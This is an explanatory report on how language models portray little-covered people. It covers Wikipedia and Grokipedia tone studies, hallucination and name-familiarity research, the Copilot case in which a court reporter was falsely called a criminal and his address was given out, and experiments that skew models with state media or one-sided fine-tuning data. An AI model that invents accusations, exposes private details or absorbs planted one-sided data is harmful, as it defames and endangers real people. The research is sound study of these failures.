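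Bayer also notes that Rozado seems not to have checked GPT-3.5's scores against human ratings. One paragraph in the published data says that a union has clashed with the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, and GPT-3.5 scored it as negative toward the institute. GPT-3.5 scored another paragraph, a plain description of the institute's mission and history, as positive. Neither paragraph seems slanted. The size or direction of any political bias may also depend on the country. Bayer cites a study that found less coverage of centre-left MPs in Germany and France, with partisan editing as a plausible cause.

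Johnson and colleagues recommend using tone scores only in tightly controlled comparisons, such as between an article and the sources it cites. For a sparsely covered person, that would be a much better test than comparing party averages. If the cited sources average −0.8 in tone and the article scores −0.3, the editors have softened the language. Someone would still have to check which facts they kept and whether they missed any good sources. The guidance comes largely from Wikipedia's host, which has an interest in how researchers judge the site, but it seems sound.

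Rozado also looked for signs that Wikipedia's associations had reached OpenAI's models. He used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. He built one set from Wikipedia and obtained another from OpenAI, then measured how closely the political terms were associated with positive and negative words in each. The associations in the two sets were mildly to moderately correlated.

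This correlation would be expected if OpenAI's models had learned the associations from Wikipedia, but also if both had picked them up from the news. Rozado acknowledges that a hidden common cause is possible but argues that influence from Wikipedia is more likely. Wikipedia probably did contribute something, given how widely developers use it. But a model trained on the same newspapers and never on Wikipedia might show much of the same correlation. Embeddings also show only associations between words, not what a chatbot would write about a person.

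### Comparing similar people

Comparing biographies of similar people can reduce the problem of differences in conduct and career. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) began with 444,045 English biographies of living people. They matched people by the categories editors attached to the articles, such as "Directors of Apple Inc.", and gave rare categories more weight than common ones. An American actress might be matched with an American actor.

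Biographies of Asian Americans were longer on average than those in the comparison group without matching (738 words against 711), but shorter with matching (792 against 854). Biographies of African Americans were nearly 200 words longer without matching, but did not differ significantly in length with it. The simple averages had therefore combined the effect of ethnicity with the effects of other factors, such as occupation.

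In 64,828 matched pairs, women's biographies averaged 669 words and men's 792. Women's biographies also averaged fewer edits, 126 against 147, but they were newer. Dividing average edits by average age in months gives about 1.14 edits a month for both groups. This rough check suggests that much of the difference in edits comes from the articles' age rather than from neglect by editors. The comparison with Greenstein and Zhu's political articles, which averaged 1,924 revisions, may matter more for sparsely covered people. Ordinary biographies get far less of the editing that seems to reduce bias.

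Field and colleagues did not measure tone, and a shorter article isn't necessarily a harsher one. In the newspaper research described earlier, women's Wikipedia biographies were more positive than men's. But biographies also differed in which facts editors emphasised. Sections on personal life took up 7.3% of the average article about a transgender woman and 1.9% of the matched articles about men, and they often discussed gender identity. An article can draw attention to a private matter without using loaded words. Field and colleagues left out very short articles and those marked as incomplete, so these results don't cover the thinnest biographies.

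### An encyclopedia with one author

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok and meant to be less biased than Wikipedia. Grokipedia has a single author instead of Wikipedia's many editors, so its articles might get fewer corrections from people with opposing views. Two studies in 2026 compared the encyclopedias' articles about politicians.

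*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined 1,394 pairs of articles on members of government around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, they rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia articles as biased in either direction. All four models found more bias in Grokipedia. The exact percentages mean little, because the models differed greatly in strictness and nobody compared them with human raters.

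The researchers also had expert scores for the politicians' parties on nine political dimensions. On Grokipedia, a one-standard-deviation increase in support for right-wing economic policy was associated with a rating 0.22 points more favourable. The effect on Wikipedia was not significant. An equal increase in support for gay and transgender equality was associated with a rating 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia and 0.10 points lower on Grokipedia. These effects are modest on a five-point scale. Political views explained 22% of the variation in ratings on Grokipedia and 6% on Wikipedia.

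Koch and Posztos (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* after analyzing biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. An article's lean was the average probability of supporting conservatives minus that of supporting liberals. In the 572 Republican biographies in their February sample, Grokipedia's lean was on average 0.126 further right than Wikipedia's. In the 590 Democratic biographies, the average difference was only 0.001.

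Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right, so Koch and Posztos argue that this shift is not a preference for Republicans, even though it looks like one. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, they compared each article's lean with a score for how conservatively the politician had voted. Articles leaned further right as that score rose in both encyclopedias, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437 against 0.210). Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily showed no extra shift.

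One study found favouritism toward the economic right, and the other found exaggeration in both directions. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. An article can sound more liberal because it describes a senator's liberal positions at greater length, without being any more favourable to the senator. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish describing a position from supporting it. The samples also differed, with one covering governments around the world and the other covering two American parties.

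The stretching was also asymmetrical. The voting scores run from roughly −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative, and the shift is zero at about −0.3 on Koch and Posztos's fitted line. Grokipedia therefore tended to move moderate Democrats to the right as well. That makes the two studies easier to reconcile, though it doesn't show which encyclopedia is closer to a balanced account. For example, Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an anti-abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description is accurate, and a balanced biography might well include it somewhere.

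Neither study tests what happens when one critic has written most of the sources. Across the 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most not about American politicians, the average shift was only 0.002. But everyone in that set had articles in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia, and shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Grokipedia is also an imperfect guide to what a lone human editor would do, since Grok's training and instructions may affect its articles more than the lack of other editors does.

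Many people with a public role have no Wikipedia article. Vlahos and colleagues looked for articles on 6,846 members of government and could collect only 1,836 pairs of articles, mainly because the other politicians lacked an entry in at least one of the two encyclopedias. A town councillor is much less likely to have an article. If a model has learned anything about the councillor, it probably learned it from the local newspaper or the critic's blog, with no Wikipedia editor to soften the wording or reject the source.

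## What models recall and invent about little-covered people

A chatbot that doesn't search the web can answer a question about a town councillor only from what its model learned in training. It may recall something true, make something up, or reply that it has no information, depending largely on how often the councillor appeared in the training text.

### Why frequency matters

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model computes in successive stages called layers. The early layers build up associations with Obama's name, the middle layers carry them to the end of the sentence, and the upper layers select the one that fits, Honolulu. These associations tend to be stronger the more often a name appears in training. Brenda Johnston's name appears rarely or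 never, so the middle layers have little to carry forward. The model still processes the words "born in the city of", so it produces a plausible city such as Portland.

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early research on popularity and recall. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how often people and things appeared in a pretraining corpus and compared the counts with models' answers to factual questions. PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions from the same year, used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each subject was. Both found a strong link between a subject's popularity and models' recall. FActScore, also from 2023, tested whole biographies of 183 people instead of short answers.

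In FActScore, one language model splits another's biography into single facts, such as a birthplace or a job, and checks each fact against Wikipedia. The biography's factual precision is

precision = supported facts / all facts stated.

A biography that states 30 facts, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8. Omissions don't lower the score, so a model that mentioned only the councillor's late tax bill and got the details right would have a precision of 1, even though its description was one-sided.

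Braslavski and colleagues applied a version of this method to 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each category into three groups with equal shares of its Wikipedia page views, so the best-known group is small and the least-known group is very large.

| Factual precision in English | Best known | Middle | Least known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
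| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones. It stated about 30 facts about a river in the best-known group, and roughly 22 of them had support. For a river in the least-known group, it stated about 27, and only half had support. A reader could not tell from the length of an answer that the model knew less about the obscure rivers.

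An unsupported fact may still be true, because Wikipedia's pages on obscure subjects are short. But when the researchers added other Wikipedia pages that link to the subject, GPT-5's score for the least-known group rose only from 0.50 to 0.52 for rivers, and it fell for disasters and cars. So missing evidence probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, although the small model that did the checking may have handled the extra text poorly. The study didn't include people, and it left out subjects with very short Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well recall more, but a councillor with no Wikipedia page is more obscure than any subject in the table.

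One study seems to contradict this pattern. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues analysed 100 million statements from GPT-4.1. The project that produced them asked the model for facts about one subject, then about everything named in the answer, and so on. More than a million of the subjects were people. Another model checked a sample against web search results and judged 74.2% of the statements about people true, 6.5% plausible and 19.3% false. Accuracy held steady as the questioning moved further from the starting point, even though fewer of the subjects appeared in Wikidata.

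The difference probably comes from who chose the subjects. Braslavski and colleagues picked the rivers themselves, while GPT-4.1 was asked only about people it had already named. A model has usually learned something about a person it names on its own, but it may have learned nothing about a local councillor a user asks about.

### Errors with and without a basis

Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements they could not verify. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the answer was wrong, though usually closely related to the right one. In one case, GPT-4.1 matched William McKinley with the wrong Ohio congressional district. Such an error is harmless when it concerns a river's tributary, but it could be serious if the model attached a real accusation to the wrong council member.

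Cheang and colleagues studied how such errors arise. "Chicago" appears so often near Obama's name that a model may give it as his birthplace. They call this an associated hallucination because it comes from a real association with the name. An error like Portland for Brenda Johnston is an unassociated hallucination. They told the two apart by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more for a wrong answer than for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated.

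They gave 12,293 fill-in questions to each of two small open models and grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Type of answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 29% of errors for the most-viewed subjects (14 out of 48), but only about 1% for the least-viewed (1 out of 95). So this model's false statements about obscure subjects were very rarely distortions of something it had read about them. This is somewhat reassuring for an obscure person with a hostile critic, because most of the false statements would have nothing to do with the critic. It's less reassuring with larger models, which learn more about rare names and so may have more associations to get wrong.

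When the model made unassociated errors, it also spread its probability over many possible answers. A user who asks several times where Brenda Johnston was born and gets several cities can reasonably conclude that the answers are guesses. Getting the same city every time is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, since a model with a strong but misleading association might answer "Chicago" each time.

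### How models recognise a name

Models seem to have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features were active almost only when the text named a subject the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James. Others were active for names the model did not recognize, such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. The same features distinguished known from unknown players, films, cities and songs.

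The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model answered questions. When they strengthened the "unfamiliar" feature, the smaller model declined to answer almost every time, even when asked about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "familiar" feature, the model stopped declining to answer about Wilson Brown and invented details. This is good evidence that the features help cause refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently made use of a signal that already existed.

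Invented names make such experiments harder to interpret because a model might react only to the unusual strings of letters. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, therefore also compared known people and things with real ones that the models did not know. An internal signal separated the two groups with a score of 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison of known and invented athletes, name length alone scored 0.61 to 0.68.

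A familiar name doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues trained several detectors to tell Llama's correct answers from its errors, some using the model's internal activity and others using simpler clues such as popularity. The detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, which draw on real information about the subject. When a model wrongly gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, its internal activity is similar to that for a correct answer because it is recalling something real about him.

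*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether models can recall facts about a person. Its measure, NameRank, is the share of 36 leading models that can give at least one specific, correct fact about the person that isn't in the question or easy to guess. Refusals and fluent biographies of the wrong person both score zero. At a NameRank of 0.12, about four of the 36 models can give such a fact, and the other 32 decline or make something up. Whether a landlord or employer gets a real answer about someone may therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

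### Declining to answer

A model should ideally decline to describe a subject it can't identify, but models differ widely in how often they decline. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen Wikidata subjects, including people, businesses and paintings. GPT-5 declined to answer 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 37% and GPT-5 mini 50%, while GPT-4.1 declined less than 1% of the time. None of these is among the newest models, so the exact rates are out of date.

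Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the small models, each gave an answer that broadly matched the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a description that didn't fit the subject for 30% of the questions and declined to answer 31%, while Gemma gave one that didn't fit for 59% and declined only 2.5%. Llama's refusals mostly replaced false answers and don't appear to have reduced the number of good ones.

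Training a model to decline questions works much better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had previously led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. This training may therefore work well for questions about people the model has never encountered, but much less well for questions about people whose names carry misleading associations.

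Newer models still sometimes treat unknown names as familiar. In October 2026, for *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song gave three current models made-up names, told them not to guess, and asked whether they recognised a specific person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5% of the names, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. Some of these claims may have been correct, because the researchers screened out only names that belonged to fairly notable people, so a made-up name could still match a lesser-known real person.

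Refusals also have a downside. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines whenever a name seems unfamiliar will decline more often for people and things in the long tail. Declining is clearly better than inventing a biography for a job applicant the model has never encountered, but it also withholds a deserved warning about a corrupt official whose dealings one reporter has documented.

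The familiarity signal might also favour a prolific critic. If an official's only coverage is a report on a charity run, the name may remain unfamiliar and the model will decline to answer questions about them. If a critic then publishes fourteen articles about the official, the name may become familiar enough for the model to answer, but most of what it has learned will come from the critic. This is an inference from how recognition works, and no one seems to have tested it on real officials.

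### What supplies the tone when facts run out

If a model has no facts about a person and answers anyway, the question is one likely source of its tone. When Llama made unassociated errors, its internal states stayed fairly similar from one name to the next, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to the shared wording of the prompts. They tested only fill-in sentences, but if longer answers work the same way, a user who asks why a councillor is controversial may get a critical answer about almost any councillor.

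Without a leading question, a model's description of a little-covered person may be bland. Braslavski and colleagues found that models used a less varied vocabulary for obscure disasters and rivers than for famous ones, but found almost no difference for cars. We would expect repetitive wording from a model that is filling in a template, and a template for a local official is probably mildly positive or neutral.

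First names noticeably affected what older models wrote. In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord asked several early models to continue sentences that gave only a person's first name. When a sentence began like a CNN report and ended with "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 99% probability of being the next word. They also had the models write passages beginning "Donald is a" and scored how negative the passages were. The largest GPT-2 averaged 0.55 for Donald, almost three standard deviations above the mean of 0.33 across all names. Alice scored 0.62 without an obvious politician as a namesake, so famous namesakes can't explain all of the variation. Shwartz and colleagues suspect that models write neutral text by default when they treat a person as hypothetical.

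Current models seem to be much less sensitive to a shared first name. Wang and Song wrote short notes about ordinary people and varied only the name, using the names of 995 public figures and matched alternatives. Some notes gave almost no information beyond details like a fondness for long walks and a vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation, age and country from the note alone, or answer that they couldn't tell. Sharing only a first name or only a surname with a celebrity led to no unsupported labels and had no reliable effect on how the models rated applicants for leadership.

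When the person in a note had a celebrity's exact full name, GPT-5.6 Luna assigned them the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the name was made up. When the instructions promised a bonus for specific answers, the gap grew to 29 points. The other two models never made this mistake under the standard instructions. In the leadership task, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average rating of thinly described applicants by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from a baseline of 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but Wang and Song could not confirm that rise in the data they had held back for checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings didn't change.

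These effects disappeared when the note contained the relevant facts. If it described a plumber in Winnipeg, no model gave the celebrity's occupation. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name also eliminated the unsupported labels. So the danger is greatest for someone with a famous namesake and almost no information of their own. The study selected celebrities for their popularity, not their notoriety, so it can't show how much harm comes from sharing a name with a murderer.

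An obscure namesake could be a bigger problem for most people. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, point out that models learn from strings of letters, without a stable identifier for each person. They extracted facts from GPT-5.1 and found 131,990 people and things that shared a name with at least one other. Shared names are also more common among less popular subjects, as Braslavski and colleagues found with rivers. A model might merge a councillor with a convicted fraudster of the same name who lives two hundred miles away, and few readers would know enough to notice.

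Names also suggest a person's sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a model can apply stereotypes about those groups. All three of Wang and Song's models often inferred gender from a name alone, although they were instructed to rely on the text. Shwartz and colleagues cite earlier work in which merely mentioning a demographic group led models to write stereotyped passages. Ghosh and colleagues analysed a project for which GPT-4.1 listed people, including almost 40 female nurses for every male nurse and more than two male software engineers for every female one. A model could easily combine these tendencies in an invented biography. But none of these studies measured how favourably current models write about unknown people from different groups, so the size of any effect on tone is uncertain.

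Topics mentioned beside a name can change how a model rates a person, even when they reveal nothing about that person. Wang and Song added a sentence to some applicants' notes saying that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership rating by 0.19 points when the note was thin and lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed. The other two models' ratings barely changed.

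### The court reporter whom Copilot called a criminal

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent decades covering trials at the court in Tübingen. In August 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Martin Bernklau*, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot falsely accused him of serious crimes after he typed in his name and town to see how it would present his articles. Copilot described him as a 54-year-old who had confessed to child abuse, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, which cites the broadcaster SWR, reports that these descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave his full address, his telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

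The answers were moralising as well as false. In a television report hosted with an English transcript on alugha, a video-translation platform, Bernklau reads out a Copilot reply calling it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. The accusations disappeared after a data protection officer contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later.

The usual explanation is that the model learned to associate Bernklau's name with the crimes. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computer scientist Simon Thorne argues that Bernklau's articles were presumably in the training text, where his byline appeared repeatedly beside words about abuse, violence and fraud. If so, this was an associated hallucination, the kind that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect. Copilot may instead have found the articles through web search. Alugha's chief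 executive notes in the television report that Copilot combines results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with ChatGPT. The model might have been given a court report and mistaken its author for the defendant.

Both explanations are plausible. Asking the same question with web search switched off would help distinguish them, but the published accounts don't include that test. The return of the accusations doesn't show which explanation is right, because if a filter stopped working, they could have come back from a learned association or from the same search results.

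Bernklau's name had probably appeared in print thousands of times, but mostly as a byline. Counting mentions of a name can therefore badly overstate how much a model could learn about the person. A name that appears on many articles may become familiar enough for the model to answer questions about the author, even though the articles contain almost nothing about that person. The model then has to draw on the surrounding text. That would explain the Bernklau case well, though nobody has examined Copilot's internal signals to check.

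Even if his court reports were perfectly fair, they would not have prevented the problem, which was false facts about him rather than slant. The same thing could happen to a blogger who criticizes an official. Fourteen articles about contract fraud would put the blogger's name beside the word "fraud" fourteen times, and a model might eventually accuse the blogger of fraud.

### Unknown people and thinly known people

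When asking whether a model adopts one writer's view, it helps to divide sparsely covered people into two groups. A person is unknown to a model if it can recall nothing specific about them, and thinly known if it can recall at least one correct fact but not many. The same person can be unknown to one model and thinly known to another, which an intermediate NameRank would show.

The evidence about unknown people is fairly strong. Models have a signal for unfamiliar names and sometimes decline to answer because of it. When a small model did answer about the least-viewed subjects, nearly all its errors had little connection to the name. A critic's articles can't influence such an answer much unless the chatbot finds them through web search. If the answer is unflattering, the likely causes are the question, a namesake, a stereotype or chance.

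There is also good evidence that models can recall very obscure subjects. Hu and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 people and things that GPT-5.1 had named and found that 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers. They verified 90.5% of the missing ones on the web. Many may not have been people, since the full collection includes 309 separate law faculties, each called "Faculty of Law". Still, a model could plausibly recall a local official who is missing from such databases.

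None of these studies traced a recalled fact back to the writer who reported it, so the claim that a model can recall one writer's account of a person is an inference. The inference is strong for facts. If only one reporter ever wrote about an official's contracts and a model can describe them correctly without searching, the information almost certainly came from that reporter or someone who repeated it. The inference is weaker for tone, because the model might have learned that the contracts went to a cousin without learning to call the arrangement a "scheme".

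The effect of frequency on recall could make a model's account of a person even more one-sided than the coverage. In the invented example of the official with 20 documents, one critic wrote 14, and six other people wrote one each. Suppose that all 14 of the critic's articles discuss the contracts in different words, that each of the other documents covers a different event, and that the model recalls a topic only if at least ten documents mention it. The number ten is arbitrary, and real models don't have such a sharp cutoff. The model would recall the contracts but not the charity run, the ribbon-cutting or anything else. Everything it recalled would come from the critic, who wrote only 70% of the documents. With a cutoff of 20 documents, the model would recall nothing about the official.

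With the cutoff at ten, the model would keep the most important fact about an official who really was corrupt and lose only trivia. But if the accusation was unsupported, a single article reporting that an investigation cleared the official would fall below the cutoff.

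## How the tone of training text becomes a model's stance

A model that has learned about an official's contracts could describe them as purchases or as a scheme. Which word it uses depends partly on the words used in its training text, because pretraining teaches facts and wording in the same way.

### From a word to a stance

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Councillor Hale defended the scheme", about an invented councillor. During pretraining, the model processes "Councillor Hale defended the" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give "plan" 10% and "scheme" 1%. The training program then compares this prediction with the real next word and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was:

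loss = −ln(probability of the actual next word).

The loss here is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If the model had given "scheme" a probability of 10%, the loss would have been about 2.3. The program changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, so "scheme" becomes a little more likely next time.

Part of that change affects how the model writes about officials in general, and part affects what it associates with Hale's name. If "scheme", "cronies" and "refused to answer" keep appearing near the name, a single association between the name and disapproval helps the model predict all three. The model might then call Hale "shady", even if the critic never used that word.

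If 70% of the sentences about Hale continue critically, a model minimises its average loss by giving critical continuations a probability of 70%. This holds whether Hale deserves the criticism or is being smeared, because the loss doesn't measure whether the criticism is true.

A model could learn that "scheme" follows Hale's name on the critic's blog and still predict "plan" in an encyclopedia article, but only if its training text includes examples of both. If the critic wrote nearly everything about Hale, the training text contains few examples of how anyone else would describe the councillor.

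Repetition strengthens these associations. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews research on memorisation and concludes that repeating text in training reliably increases how much of it people can extract from a model. Larger models memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions. Consistent wording probably helps because each repetition changes the model's weights in much the same direction.

Some variety in wording, however, helps models learn facts. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the training text substantially improved models' answers to questions about it. A critic who makes the same accusation in fourteen separately written articles provides both repetition and variety.

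### A simple model of the critic's pull

A shrinkage model is a statistical method that pulls an estimate based on little evidence toward a general average. Here is a simple version for a language model's stance:

stance = (k × prior + sum of tones) / (k + n).

The prior is the tone the model would take toward a local official it knew nothing about, n is the number of documents about this particular official, and k is the number of documents that would carry as much weight as the prior. This illustration uses k = 10 and a prior of +0.1, but nobody has measured k for a real model.

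For the official with 20 documents, fourteen by the critic at −0.8 and six by others at +0.2, the formula gives

(10 × 0.1 − 11.2 + 1.2) / (10 + 20) = −9 / 30 = −0.30.

The table compares this case with two other officials. One has only two documents, both by the critic. The other has 2,000, of which the critic still wrote fourteen, and the rest have a tone of +0.2.

| Documents | By the critic | Stance without the critic's documents | Stance with them | Difference |
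|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 14 | +0.14 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| 2,000 | 14 | +0.20 | +0.19 | −0.01 |

The critic affects the model's stance most in the middle case. With two documents, the model relies mostly on its prior, and with 2,000, the other writers outweigh the critic. The pass-through for the critic's articles is the number of those articles divided by k + n, which is 0.17 with two documents, 0.47 in the middle case and 0.007 with 2,000.

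These results depend heavily on k. If k were 1,000, the official with 20 documents would get a stance of +0.09, almost the same as the prior. If k were 1, the stance would be −0.47. So the formula can explain why someone with moderate coverage might be the most exposed to one critic, but it doesn't determine whether "moderate" means 20 documents or 20,000.

The formula is also smoother than real learning seems to be. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. Models with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) recalled almost nothing about these people when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but recalled 80% of the facts at 40%.

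Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, a smaller model recalled almost none of them even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Until each biography is common enough, the model reduces its loss more by using that capacity for general web text. Larger models had lower thresholds, and recall improved when the researchers left out some of the people and repeated the others more often.

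Gu and colleagues tried to fit information about hundreds of thousands of people into very small models, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a modern chatbot would treat one official. But the chatbot may well show the same sudden jump. If so, its stance would stay at its prior until the official's name became frequent enough, and then change quickly. The official with two documents would get +0.1 rather than −0.05.

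### State media and governments

The most thorough evidence that the tone of training text reaches commercial chatbots comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They use six studies, five of them about China, to argue that governments that control their national media already influence language models, without controlling the companies that make them.

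The first study looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a large public training dataset of web pages. Waight and colleagues compared its Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They found substantially overlapping wording in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to pages where a reader might not recognise its origin.

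The second study tested whether commercial models were trained on such text. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the web. This is strong evidence that the phrases were in their training text.

For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They used three sets of documents separately:

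- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random Chinese web pages that matched neither kind of state-coordinated text

They then gave every version the same assistant training in English and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama model without the extra pretraining. With only 6,400 scripted articles in the extra pretraining, the answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

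The matched articles are the most useful part of this experiment because they covered similar events and also came from state-controlled media, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the scripted articles' larger effect. But the 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the model became. A model that became slightly more favourable on eight questions out of ten would get the same score as one that became much more favourable on those eight. Llama also processed the scripted articles near the end of its training, and Waight and colleagues warn that later examples probably have more influence. The same articles scattered through ordinary pretraining might have had a weaker effect.

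The fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, because models draw more on text in the language of the question. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language so that they couldn't tell which was which. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. On the China questions, an LLM judge chose it 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party.

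The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more often models portrayed its government favourably in the national language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries may also write favourably about their governments out of fear or conviction. But the trend didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those languages, so a general tendency for some languages to produce more positive answers doesn't fully explain it.

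These audits used models from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues also replicated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country audit with the newest models at the time of publication, and put these replications on a companion website.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their collection misses much of the state's influence on the media, and that they don't know how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. No experiment could show what a commercial model would write if it had never seen state media. They also accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. The studies are convincing evidence that the effect exists, but not of how large it is. When a model's answers differ between languages, the difference also doesn't show which answer is more balanced, since English-language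 text about a government can be slanted too.

Heads of state are widely covered, and models have seen Xi's name in an enormous number of documents. The Chinese government had hundreds of thousands of articles, while the official's critic had fourteen. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution has the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text, words its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training text and mostly confined to one country. A critic could easily word key ideas consistently. A little-known name also resembles a rare language in that there is little other text to compete with. But fourteen articles may be far short of a critical mass.

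How a model portrays a person with little coverage may also depend more on which developer made the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared four pretraining datasets and found that they leaned the same way on policy issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. Policy debates fill so much of the web that any large sample is likely to contain similar views. If the web has only 20 documents about an official, one dataset could include the critic's blog and another could miss it.

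### Changing the text on purpose

Waight and colleagues could not change what commercial models had been trained on, but in experiments with smaller models, researchers can control exactly how much one-sided text a model gets.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, gave four small chat models extra training on 100 question-and-answer pairs about a well-known public figure, all with negative answers, and 100 pairs on unrelated topics, with a mix of positive and negative answers. They then asked each model 100 questions about the figure and 100 about other topics, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

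| Model | Average rating, public figure | Average rating, other topics | Negative answers about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
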